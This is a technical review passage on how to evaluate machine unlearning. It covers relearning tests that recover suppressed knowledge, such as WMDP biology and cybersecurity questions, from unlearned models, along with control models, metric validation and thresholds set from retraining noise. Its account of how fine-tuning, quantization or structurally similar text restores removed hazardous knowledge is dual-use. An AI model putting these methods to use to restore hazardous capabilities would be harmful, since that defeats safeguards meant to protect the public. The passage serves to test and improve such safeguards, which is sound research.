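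### Whether slower is better

Glarou and Jaggi count every additional token an attacker needs as an improvement, and so do Rathi and Radford. Chundawat and colleagues want the unlearned model to relearn neither faster nor slower than the retrained model. Lee and colleagues are closer to this view, since they use a model trained on filtered data as the gold standard for resistance.

They disagree because they make different claims. If a developer claims that the forget set no longer influences the model, relearning should take as long as it does after retraining, within retraining noise. Unusually slow relearning is then a failure because it is a trace of the forget set. Someone could fine-tune the model on several subjects and identify the removed one as the subject it learned most slowly. DETER could not support this claim however slowly its models relearn, because it trains on the forget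 set.

If a developer releases a model's weights and wants to make a hazardous subject hard to restore, slower relearning is better, even when it is already slower than the retrained model's, as long as the model remains useful for other things. DETER meets that condition fairly well. Its loss on general text was almost unchanged, and its loss on biology questions was 0.59 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

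Slow relearning isn't evidence of ignorance under either standard. If the unlearned model relearns faster than several retrained models, that is good evidence that something survived, because its advantage must have come from the forget set. If it relearns more slowly, it may know less than the reference, but it may also be starting from a lower score because of suppression, or its weights may have become harder to train on that subject.

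Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that an unlearned image generator can relearn either more slowly or faster than a retrained model learns. They made the generators forget a class of pictures by training them on the retain set while keeping those updates from affecting the forget set. On MNIST, the unlearned model regained the forgotten digit more slowly than a retrained model learned it, and they conclude that unlearning had succeeded. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the unlearned model was faster than the retrained one, and they conclude that it still encoded the forgotten faces. The conclusion about the faces is safer. The digit may really be gone, but the model could also have relearned it slowly because changes to the weights made digits of that shape harder to learn. The results also show that a method can pass a relearning test on simple data and fail it on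 more complex data.

DETER's starting scores suggest that missing knowledge is at most part of the reason it relearns slowly. The filtered model, which had seen hardly any medical documents, was 0.21 nats worse than the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed text, while DETER was 8.04 nats worse. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't make a model that bad at predicting English sentences about medicine, so the gradient ascent must have disrupted how DETER processes such text. DETER may also know less than the filtered model, since the ascent steps work against whatever medicine it picks up from the remaining pages. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how much of the resistance to relearning comes from missing knowledge and how much from the way the model organizes what it has learned. One way to find out would be to teach both models facts about invented diseases, which neither could already know. If DETER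 were 20 times slower at learning those too, its resistance would come from a general difficulty in learning about medicine, and would be little evidence of what it knew.

How much a factor of 20 matters in practice depends on how much text is needed to begin with. For a model with a billion parameters, 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the pretraining data. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly a minute on one modern data-center GPU. Someone who already had the medical papers would barely notice the difference from filtering. The factor would matter more for a subject on which little has been published. If an attacker needed 1,000 relevant papers to restore a filtered model and 20,000 to restore a suppressed one, and only 3,000 existed, suppression might stop an attack that filtering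 would not, although the attacker could still try training on the same papers several times. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, and only models of up to about a billion parameters, so whether the factor holds for hazardous subjects or larger models is unknown.

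## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

If an unlearned model's score rises after further training in a relearning test, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. It may also have taught the model the answers, or just how to handle the test. To tell these apart, researchers can give the same training to a model that never learned the forget set. Any gain in that model's score must come from what the training taught it.

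Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, express this control as a formula:

leakage = (U after − U before) − (M after − M before)

U and M are the unlearned and retrained models' scores on the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule that ignores the starting scores. Under this rule, the unlearned model should not score higher than the retrained one after the same training.

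The two rules can give quite different results, as these hypothetical scores on a multiple-choice test show:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Never-trained | 26% | 45% | 19 |
| Retrained | 38% | 46% | 8 |

The never-trained model gains more than the retrained one, perhaps because it still has to learn how the questions work. Leakage is therefore 11 points when measured against the never-trained model and 22 against the retrained model. Comparing final scores instead gives differences of 15 and 14 points, which depend much less on the choice of reference. Final scores are usually the safer comparison, because gains also include any improvement from undoing suppression.

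### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, try to recover unlearned facts without teaching them again. They collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They then train the model on T and test it on V. If the unlearning method hid all the facts in a similar way, training that uncovers T should uncover V too. Because T contains no information about V, correct answers about V should come from what was already in the weights.

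Their definition of removal is that the right answer to a question no longer has any influence on the weights. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original model's weights, U is now the unlearning procedure, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training data had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess.

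Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU exam questions and on WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. Each trial used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. Their measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V / original model's accuracy on V

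with both accuracies measured after training on T. The rate was above 88% for every method when the model had learned the facts in pretraining. Giving the original model the same training allows for better test-taking, but the ratio makes no allowance for guessing. Suppose the original scores 60%. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original's lead over guessing. That would still be most of the knowledge.

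Deeb and Roger could run the control with a model that didn't know the facts only on invented birthdays, because Llama 3 had already learned the other facts in pretraining. When they trained Llama 3 on some of the birthdays, its best score on the rest was 31.2%. Chance is 25%, the margin of error is up to 5.5 points, and picking the best result tends to inflate the score, so the training taught the model little or nothing about the remaining birthdays. For the facts from pretraining, the assumption that training on some facts (T) does not teach the others (V) depends on how carefully they chose the questions.

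The birthdays also gave a different result for unlearning. When a model learned them in fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model answers nearly all the questions correctly, an ignorant model would have a rate of 25–31%, so the test found little surviving knowledge after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks that teach a model new facts and then remove them, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning methods look better than they are.

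This result depended on removing duplicate names from the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T did recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods.

They also checked that their test can find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held the information. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering T may not help with V. The design also doesn't work for skills such as programming,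 which nobody can divide into independent facts.

### Newer methods under the same test

The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Their technique, MCU, targets the minor directions instead. They combined it with CIR, which filters the main directions out of each weight update, and MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of some of the model's layers. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

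| Method | Before training on T | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

The second method had a smaller gain than the third, which suggests it is more robust, but the third had a lower final score. The third method started about 5 points below chance, so part of its gain only brought it back to chance. The last method had the smallest gain and the lowest final score, and it lowered the model's MMLU score only from 65.1% to 64.7%. Its final score of 31.6% could come from some surviving knowledge or from practice on T. Training a model whose pretraining data was filtered to remove cybersecurity content on the same questions would help show which.

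The MMLU score matters because a broken model can also fail to relearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that an RMU model regained 27 points on WMDP after further training, while models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. Low recovery is therefore evidence of removal only if the model can still learn other things normally.

### When the control model improves too

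Łucki and colleagues' RMU experiment, which Feng and colleagues discuss, had no ignorant model for comparison. Unlearning had removed 34.5 points on WMDP's biology questions, and training on five retained examples recovered 32.5 of them. That is more than 400 additional correct answers, and five examples could hardly have taught so many separate facts. They might have taught a shortcut, such as always choosing the longest option, which scores 46% and could in principle explain about half the gain. The rest is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge had survived.

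In Feng and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, Phi-1.5 improved on questions about TOFU authors it had never encountered. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. The model may also have got better at answering multiple-choice questions, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, an unlearned model could improve after the same training even if it had kept none of the facts.

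An earlier experiment with the same model and benchmark had the opposite result. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten authors. They then retrained it on some of the forgotten answers, excluding any that mentioned a chosen book. One unlearned model had replaced the title "Le Petit Sultan" with "Tensor Law". After retraining on answers that mentioned only a different book by the same author, it produced the right title again. When unlearning had been light, more than 70% of these attempts recovered the missing title. Hu, Fu and colleagues also gave the same retraining to a Phi-1.5 model that had never been trained on TOFU. It produced the missing titles 0% of the time, both before and after the retraining.

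The difference probably comes from the test. A model that has never seen an invented book title can't produce it, but it can use general patterns to pick the right option out of four. Evaluators who want a clean control should therefore ask for names, titles or numbers that the model can only answer from memory.

### The form of the question

Feng and colleagues also found that how much knowledge a model seems to recover depends on the format of the material it is then trained on. They used NPO to make one model unlearn WMDP's biology questions and RMU to make another unlearn the biology papers. They then trained both models on retained material, presented as either questions or papers. Recovery usually took fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning.

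Recovery also depended on how Feng and colleagues scored the multiple-choice questions. When they took the model's answer to be the letter, A to D, to which it assigned the highest probability, the unlearned models tended to return to the original model's accuracy after further training. Recovery was much weaker, especially for NPO, when they scored the answer texts themselves, as in O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test.

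A model's written answers can understate what it knows, so a higher multiple-choice score is not always an exaggeration. Hu, Fu and colleagues retrained an RMU model on general text related to WMDP, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%. Its written answers hardly improved, from 1.89 to 2.24 on a ten-point scale where the original scored 5.92, and most consisted of one repeated token. When they first set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero and then retrained the model, its written answers scored 4.84. RMU had apparently blocked the model's ability to write about the subject while leaving much of the knowledge in place. A control model is still needed to measure how much of this improvement could come from learning the retraining text.

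Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (minimal information injection) and cover the ways people will actually use the model (downstream task awareness). They suggest limiting how much information a tester may supply and reporting results for every combination of formats. They estimate that an optimized prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, which is enough to specify the answers it elicits, since those take roughly 1,430 bits.

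Counting bits gives only a rough idea of what a model can learn from a text. A thousand pages on an unrelated subject contain far more bits than a list of answers but may not help with the test. Running the same treatment on a model that never had the knowledge measures the change in score, which is what matters.

### Recovery from retained data alone

Siddiqui and colleagues reduced the risk of new teaching further by leaving the forget set out of relearning altogether. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them unlearn 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. Several unlearning methods cut accuracy on these photographs to around 50%, about the level of a model retrained without the photographs. They then trained all the models for ten more epochs on only the retain set. With methods such as SCRUB and circuit breaking, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%,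 while the retrained model's accuracy stayed around 50%.

Both models had the same training, and none of it included the forgotten images, so the extra recovery must come from traces of those images in the unlearned models. The result was similar when the 500 images came from all ten classes, where a classifier could no longer score well by calling too many things airplanes.

The researchers needed to use unusual photographs. A retrained model classifies typical airplanes almost perfectly without having seen those particular pictures, so relearning them could not reveal leftover knowledge. When the researchers included some of the forgotten airplanes in the training, the retrained model, which serves as the control, also improved slightly on the others. It did not improve when the forgotten images came from all classes, probably because unusual pictures of different things have little in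 common.

Recovery was slightly weaker when new images of the same kinds replaced the retain set. The unlearning methods that left the weights closest to the original model's were the most vulnerable to recovery. Both findings suggest that training on familiar data can move a model back towards its earlier state.

Fazel and colleagues describe how this can happen in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities such as people and places. To remove a fact, an unlearning method changes the numbers that represent its entities, which also damages other facts about them. Further training repairs those other facts by moving the numbers back, and the forgotten fact returns. A retrained model also regains something, because it can infer some missing facts from the remaining ones. A model unlearned with one method, GraphDPO, at first ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low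 as the retrained model did. After further training, it regained about as much as GraphDPO had removed, beyond the retrained model's own gain.

For language models, O'Brien and colleagues' training on Wikipedia articles, which restored the biology of circuit-broken but not filtered models, is a similar control.

### Sentence structure and topic

Some harmless data restores much more forgotten knowledge than other data. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR with relearning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, these were a description of Harry Potter, general text about wizards, and Lorem ipsum, which is meaningless filler text. More relevant text seemed to restore more.

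Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The texts differed in length, so one pass through each gave the models different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When they trained on every text for the same number of steps and took the best score, most of relevant text's advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler worked about as well as the other texts.

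They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic, and measure structural similarity by

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

where edits is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. "Born in 1965" and "born in 1936" have a similarity of 0.83, because two changes are enough and each text has 12 characters.

To test this idea, researchers made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then asked it for each author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. They retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same authors, and its average similarity to the test questions was 0.23. The second covered the full names of different authors, and its similarity was 0.45. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of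 gradient ascent, the first set restored no names, while the second restored some within a few steps of retraining.

This is good evidence of recovery, because the second set could not have taught the names. The first set contained them, in questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Fazel and colleagues report that a retrained model regained none of the forgotten facts in this kind of experiment.

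Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Training on the same phrases about other people restored the phrases and, with them, the names. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps of unlearning.

The topic of the training examples still matters in some cases. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods related to RMU and found that a few examples relevant to the forget set restored the knowledge fully, while irrelevant examples did not. Training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. Biology can't teach a model much about cybersecurity, so the method had probably hidden both subjects in the same way.

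Training on questions with the same structure as the forget set is the most likely to uncover hidden knowledge, but it can also teach a model how to do better on the test. The more closely the training resembles the test, the more important it is to give the same training to a model retrained without the forget set. The extreme case is training on the forget set itself. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that this restored performance faster than training on retained or unrelated data. They call forgetting reversible if the score returns close to the original model's, but a model never previously trained on the forget set might reach that score too, since the training supplies the answers.

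The table sets the main results beside their controls, where researchers ran them.

| Treatment | Model | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some invented birthdays | Llama 3, never taught any of them | At most 31.2% on the others | The training teaches little about the others |
| Some invented birthdays | Llama 3, with the birthdays deliberately hidden | 35% to 83% | The test can find hidden knowledge |
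| Multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors | Phi-1.5, never trained on TOFU | Better scores on other authors | A rise in an unlearned model may be new learning |
| TOFU answers without a certain book title | Phi-1.5, never trained on TOFU | 0% before and after | The text does not teach the title |
| TOFU answers without a certain book title | Phi-1.5, lightly unlearned | Over 70% success | The title was still in the weights |
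| Retained images only | Retrained classifier | Stays near 50% | The images do not teach the forgotten ones |
| Retained images only | Classifiers unlearned with SCRUB or circuit breaking | About 50% to nearly 100% | Influence of the forget set survived |
| Five retained examples | RMU model | 29.9% to 62.4% | Knowledge probably survived, but the control is missing |

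## Testing the metric and the threshold on models whose knowledge is known

Researchers can check a metric on models whose knowledge they control, but not on an ordinary unlearned model, because they don't know how much it still knows. If they train some models on a set of facts and others without it, a useful metric should give the first group clearly higher scores. They can also run the whole evaluation, including its pass threshold, on a model retrained without the forget set. If that model fails, the evaluation is not measuring successful unlearning.

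### Two pools of models

Dorna and colleagues ran the first kind of check on 60 Llama models with about a billion parameters each. Half had been trained on the facts about 20 TOFU authors and half had not. A metric might separate the two pools based on the format of the training text, so the researchers varied the format. In the pool with the facts, some models were trained on the original answers, some on paraphrases, and some on biographies of those authors. In the other pool, some were trained only on the retain set, some also on the forget questions with wrong answers, and some on biographies of celebrities. The researchers used five learning rates and two checkpoints for each version, which gave 30 models per pool.

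They summarize the separation with an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. Suppose a metric gives three models with the facts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three models without them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the facts scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, which is eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

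Dorna and colleagues use the same scores to set the threshold, choosing the one that classifies the most models correctly. In the example, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.35 both get five of the six models right. The error at 0.6 is classifying a model that has the facts as ignorant, and the error at 0.35 is the reverse. Accuracy weights both errors equally, but a biosecurity team should prefer 0.35, because missing retained knowledge is the dangerous error.

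Small differences in AUC mean little with pools of this size. For an AUC near 0.9 and 30 independent models per pool, the standard error is about 0.04, and these models are not fully independent, since pairs of checkpoints come from the same training run. None of the models in the first pool had their knowledge suppressed, so a high AUC shows only that a metric can detect ordinary knowledge. Testing directly whether it can detect suppressed knowledge would take models like those of Deeb and Roger, who deliberately hid birthdays in half of a model's layers.

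### Quantization and relearning

Dorna and colleagues approach suppression indirectly. They took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods and dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. For each metric, they kept the models that its threshold classified as having forgotten, then altered them in two ways to see whether the classification changed.

One alteration was quantization, which stores each weight with less precision (here four bits) to save memory. It adds no information about the forget set, but the rounding can undo the small weight changes that unlearning made. If the knowledge score rises afterward, the knowledge was probably there all along. The other alteration was relearning, in the form of one pass through the forget set. Scores should rise in this case, but no faster than a retrained model's. With scores that increase with knowledge, the two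 measures are

quantization stability = score before / score after

relearning stability = gain of the retrained model / gain of the unlearned model

and any value above 1 counts as 1. If quantization raises an unlearned model's score from 0.20 to 0.25, the first measure is 0.8. If relearning raises the unlearned model's score by 0.4 and the retrained model's by 0.2, the second is 0.5. Dorna and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, then combine the result with the AUC in the same way. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, which matters because a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable and useless.

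Lee, Kim and Jo, whose Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) compares activations, object that these formulas penalize only increases. Quantization can also damage a model's writing and lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge, and a metric that drops for this reason still gets full marks. They replace the formulas with symmetric ones:

quantization stability = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

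relearning stability = 1 − |gain of unlearned − gain of retrained| / (|gain of unlearned| + |gain of retrained|)

If quantization cuts a score from 0.20 to 0.10, the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.67. The symmetric relearning formula also penalizes a metric when the unlearned model relearns more slowly than the retrained one. This penalty suits a claim about influence, but not a claim that hazardous knowledge is hard to restore.

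### Which metrics did well

Extraction strength had the best overall score, 0.85, of the 12 metrics that Dorna and colleagues tested. It measures how little of the right answer a model must be given to complete the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The truth ratio had the highest AUC but did poorly under relearning, because many models that it classified as having forgotten the facts regained them faster than the retrained model learned them. Membership inference attacks also had high AUCs but were unstable. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhiwei Zhang and others in which quantization alone reversed MUSE's privacy-leakage result for a model that had seemed to pass.

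Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test in May 2026 with 20 metrics, pools of the same size and 150 unlearned models. In October 2026, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues) applied the same design to models that process both images and text, testing 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows each metric's AUC, followed by its relearning stability. It includes metrics that appear in more than one of the three tests or did well in one.

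| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.77 | not tested |
| Truth ratio | 0.95, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.99 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.92, 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79, 0.48 | 0.72, 0.20 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.91, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| Min-K%++ attack | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.30 |
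| UDS | not tested | 0.97, 0.90 | not tested |
| BLEU | not tested | not tested | 0.91, 0.99 |

The two text-only tests agree fairly well on AUC. They disagree more about stability, partly because they use different formulas. For the Min-K% attack, quantization stability was 0.48 in the first test and 0.92 in the second. A typical ratio of 0.48 would become about 0.65 under the symmetric formula, so the choice of models probably explains much of the remaining gap. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantization undoes the most unlearning. Each metric is also tested on a different set of models, because only models that pass that metric's threshold count.

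ROUGE and the truth ratio did poorly under relearning in text models, but in the multimodal test they were among the most stable metrics on LLaVA. BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, did best overall, though Chen, He and colleagues caution that overlap may depend on how closely a correct answer follows the reference wording. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a retrained model, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, had their highest AUC, 0.991, but its relearning stability was only 0.73. The text and multimodal settings differ in model, data and unlearning methods, and no experiment has isolated which of these matters. An evaluator who switches to a new kind of model should therefore build new pools instead of relying on a published ranking.

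UDS, which came first in its developers' comparison, was also tested on models with partial knowledge, a harder check than two extreme pools. At one billion parameters, a model trained on all the forget set scored 0.002. Models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of it scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, so the score is nearly proportional to the share missing. The last score is 1 by construction, because that retrained model defines the top of the scale. Among the pools, the threshold that best separated models with and without the facts was 0.77, so a model that knows none of them can score somewhat below 1. Similarity of activations, measured by CKA, came last. Its AUC was 0.65, and its relearning stability was 0.01 because even brief training rearranges activations.

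### When the retrained model loses

A metric can pass these tests and still produce a misleading ranking. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU in two ways. When the total counted only forgetting and general usefulness, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set came first with 0.87. When the total also counted privacy, measured as closeness to the retrained model on membership attacks, the same method came last with 0.009. The retrained model scored 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for usefulness, which have a harmonic mean of 0.47. (The paper's table gives 0.58 for this two-part total, repeating the three-part one.) Six of the eight methods have a two-part total above 0.47, so the first ranking mostly rewards methods for scoring higher on forgetting than the retrained model.

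Chen, He and colleagues report a similar problem without drawing attention to it. Their composite forgetting score averages eight kinds of measurement. The original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696, a difference of 0.009. The top method, again gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, scored 0.781. That is 0.085 above the retrained model, about nine times the gap between the retrained model and the original. Because the score barely separates those two models, a higher score is not evidence of better unlearning. Plain gradient ascent also had the best robustness score, 0.881, even though it reduced the model's general usefulness from 0.421 to 0.066.

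### A fixed threshold that the retrained model fails

Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung made this check systematic in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They used nine small open models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2. They ran the experiment on each model with five random seeds, for 45 cells in total. In each cell, they continued pretraining the model on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, each phrased three ways. The retrained model was trained the same way, but without the four facts to forget.

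The four facts to keep make the task realistic. Without them, a developer could unlearn perfectly by restoring the model from before it was trained on the invented facts. That rollback also erases the facts to keep. The loss on them was 6.6 nats after the rollback, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

Yang and Yeung then applied a fixed test with three parts. The first checked that the forgotten facts were no more familiar to the model than comparable facts it had never been trained on. The second required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. The third was a round trip in which the model relearned the forget set and then had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model, measured by KL divergence on retained facts and general text.

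The retrained model passed the first part in 43 of the 45 cells, the second in 11 and the third in 7. It passed all three in only one cell. Three of 820 unlearned models passed. Without the retrained model's result, a reader might have concluded from that figure that unlearning methods almost never work.

The thresholds were flawed, because even the original models, which had trained on the retained facts and never unlearned anything, usually failed to meet them. A loss of 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the right answer, but the original models' median loss was 1.20 nats, a probability of 0.30, and they met the requirement in only four cells. The round-trip threshold failed because training on the forget set changes any model somewhat, including one that already knows it. When Yang and Yeung put the original models through the round trip, the median distance from their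 starting point was 0.92 nats, and 31 of the 45 exceeded the limit. The distance generally grew with the number of training steps. At 15 steps, three of the five families stayed under 0.5 nats, with GPT-2 at 0.05, while OLMo-2 was above 1.4 nats at every number of steps tested.

### Familiar and unseen wordings

The testbed also showed that comparing an unlearned model with the retrained model can miss remaining knowledge. Researchers often compute the KL divergence between the two models on the wordings that appeared in training. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that were adequate by this measure on paraphrases that neither training nor unlearning had used. The loss on the facts targeted for unlearning was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 3.16. This means the right answers were about 17 times as likely as in a model that had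 never learned the facts.

Methods that train against particular sentences caused much of this. For gradient ascent, NPO and a related method, between 77% and 87% of the unlearned models still showed knowledge of the facts when the wording changed. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for instance by subtracting the change caused by learning the forget set, extended the forgetting to new wordings but did more damage to the retained facts.

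Cho and colleagues found the reverse on TOFU, where gradient ascent affected paraphrases more than the original sentences. An evaluator therefore has to compare the unlearned and retrained models both on the original sentences and on paraphrases held out of the procedure. The effect Yang and Yeung found may differ in size for larger models or for facts learned in ordinary pretraining, because each cell had only four facts to forget and the models were trained on them only briefly.

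### Retraining noise

A threshold also has to allow for differences between retrained models. Yang and Yeung built the retrained model three times for one cell from each family. They then compared the retrainings with one another on unseen wordings and recorded, for each family, the difference that 90% of the facts stayed within. Across families, this difference ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93.

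A difference of 0.93 nats is a factor of 2.5 in probability, and 2.92 nats is a factor of 19, so a tolerance suitable for one family can be far too strict for another. Both differences are rough estimates, because each comes from only three retrainings. Other researchers also cannot simply adopt 0.93 nats as a standard, because two retrained models in the TOFU example from Cho and colleagues differed by 7.2 nats on a single answer.

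### How many times to train the original

Retraining noise affects the reference. The unlearned model has noise of its own, part of which comes from the original model it started from. Most papers train one original and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why this can fail. If researchers train I original models and run unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average score is

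variance = (V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

V_train is the variance caused by the choice of original model, and V_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same original. Increasing J shrinks only the second term.

The researchers estimated V_train and V_unlearn by training 75 image classifiers in each of several settings and running unlearning ten times on each. For UNSIR, a method that damages a model's knowledge of the forgotten class and then repairs its knowledge of the other classes, V_train was 38.6 and V_unlearn was 22.9, in squared percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten class. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one original model therefore gives a variance of 38.6 + 22.9/10 = 40.9, or a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Averaging one run on each of ten originals takes the same number of unlearning runs but reduces the variance to (38.6 + 22.9)/10 = 6.2, or a standard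 deviation of 2.5 points.

Repeated runs from the same original model are especially misleading for deterministic methods. A corrected version of SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, returns the same model every time it starts from the same original, so ten runs show no variance. Across different originals, its variance averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

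The number of originals to train depends on the method and the precision required. For a 95% confidence interval two points wide, Lanyon and colleagues calculate an average of 1 original for one method, 12 for another, 184 for UNSIR and 1,749 for the corrected SSD. A wider interval requires far fewer originals. With UNSIR's average variances and three unlearning runs per original, their formula gives eight originals for an interval ten points wide. A pilot with perhaps five originals would show whether an evaluator's method needs few originals or many.

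Language models have the same problem, though there is less evidence for it. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on TOFU under five seeds and made each version forget two authors. After gradient ascent, forget quality covered nearly its full range from 0 to 1. Part of that spread arises because forget quality is a p-value, which can vary widely even among models that all match the retrained one. Training each original model took only about ten minutes, so training time doesn't justify using only one seed in fine-tuning experiments.

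*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between unlearned and retrained face classifiers under ten seeds. When a small image classifier had to forget randomly chosen photographs, one method left accuracy on them 49 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Continuing to train on the retain set left an average gap of only 3 points, but the standard deviation was 24 points, and individual models were often far above or below their retrained counterparts. These standard deviations also include variation in which photographs were chosen, because each seed drew a new forget set. Each set had only 18 photographs, so a single photograph changed accuracy by 5.6 points.

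### Setting a tolerance from retraining noise

Suppose an evaluator retrains five models without the forget data and measures each model's average log-probability for the right answers to the forget questions, in unseen wordings. The results are −6.1, −5.4, −6.8, −5.9 and −6.3 nats, with a mean of −6.1 and a standard deviation of 0.51. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 nats around the mean would reject two of the five, although all of them are perfect examples of unlearning.

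The evaluator can instead ask how far from the average a further retrained model might fall. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 95% of new retrained models should lie within

tolerance = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of retrained models, and t is a factor from Student's t distribution that allows for having estimated s from a few models. With five models, t is 2.78 and the tolerance is 2.78 × 0.51 × 1.10, or about 1.6 nats. The number of retrained models matters a lot when it is small:

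| Retrained models | Tolerance, if s stays at 0.51 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 nats |
| 5 | 1.6 nats |
| 10 | 1.2 nats |
| 20 | 1.1 nats |

With this method, noisy retraining or too few retrained models makes the test easier to pass. If the original model scores −1.5 nats, the gap between it and the retrained average is 4.6 nats. An unlearned model that scores −4.6 is within the tolerance for five retrained models, yet it is still 1.5 nats above their average, so it keeps about a third of the original's advantage. The evaluator should therefore report the tolerance as a share of the gap and decline to give a result if that share is large. Retraining more models lowers the tolerance, as does averaging over more facts, which reduces s.

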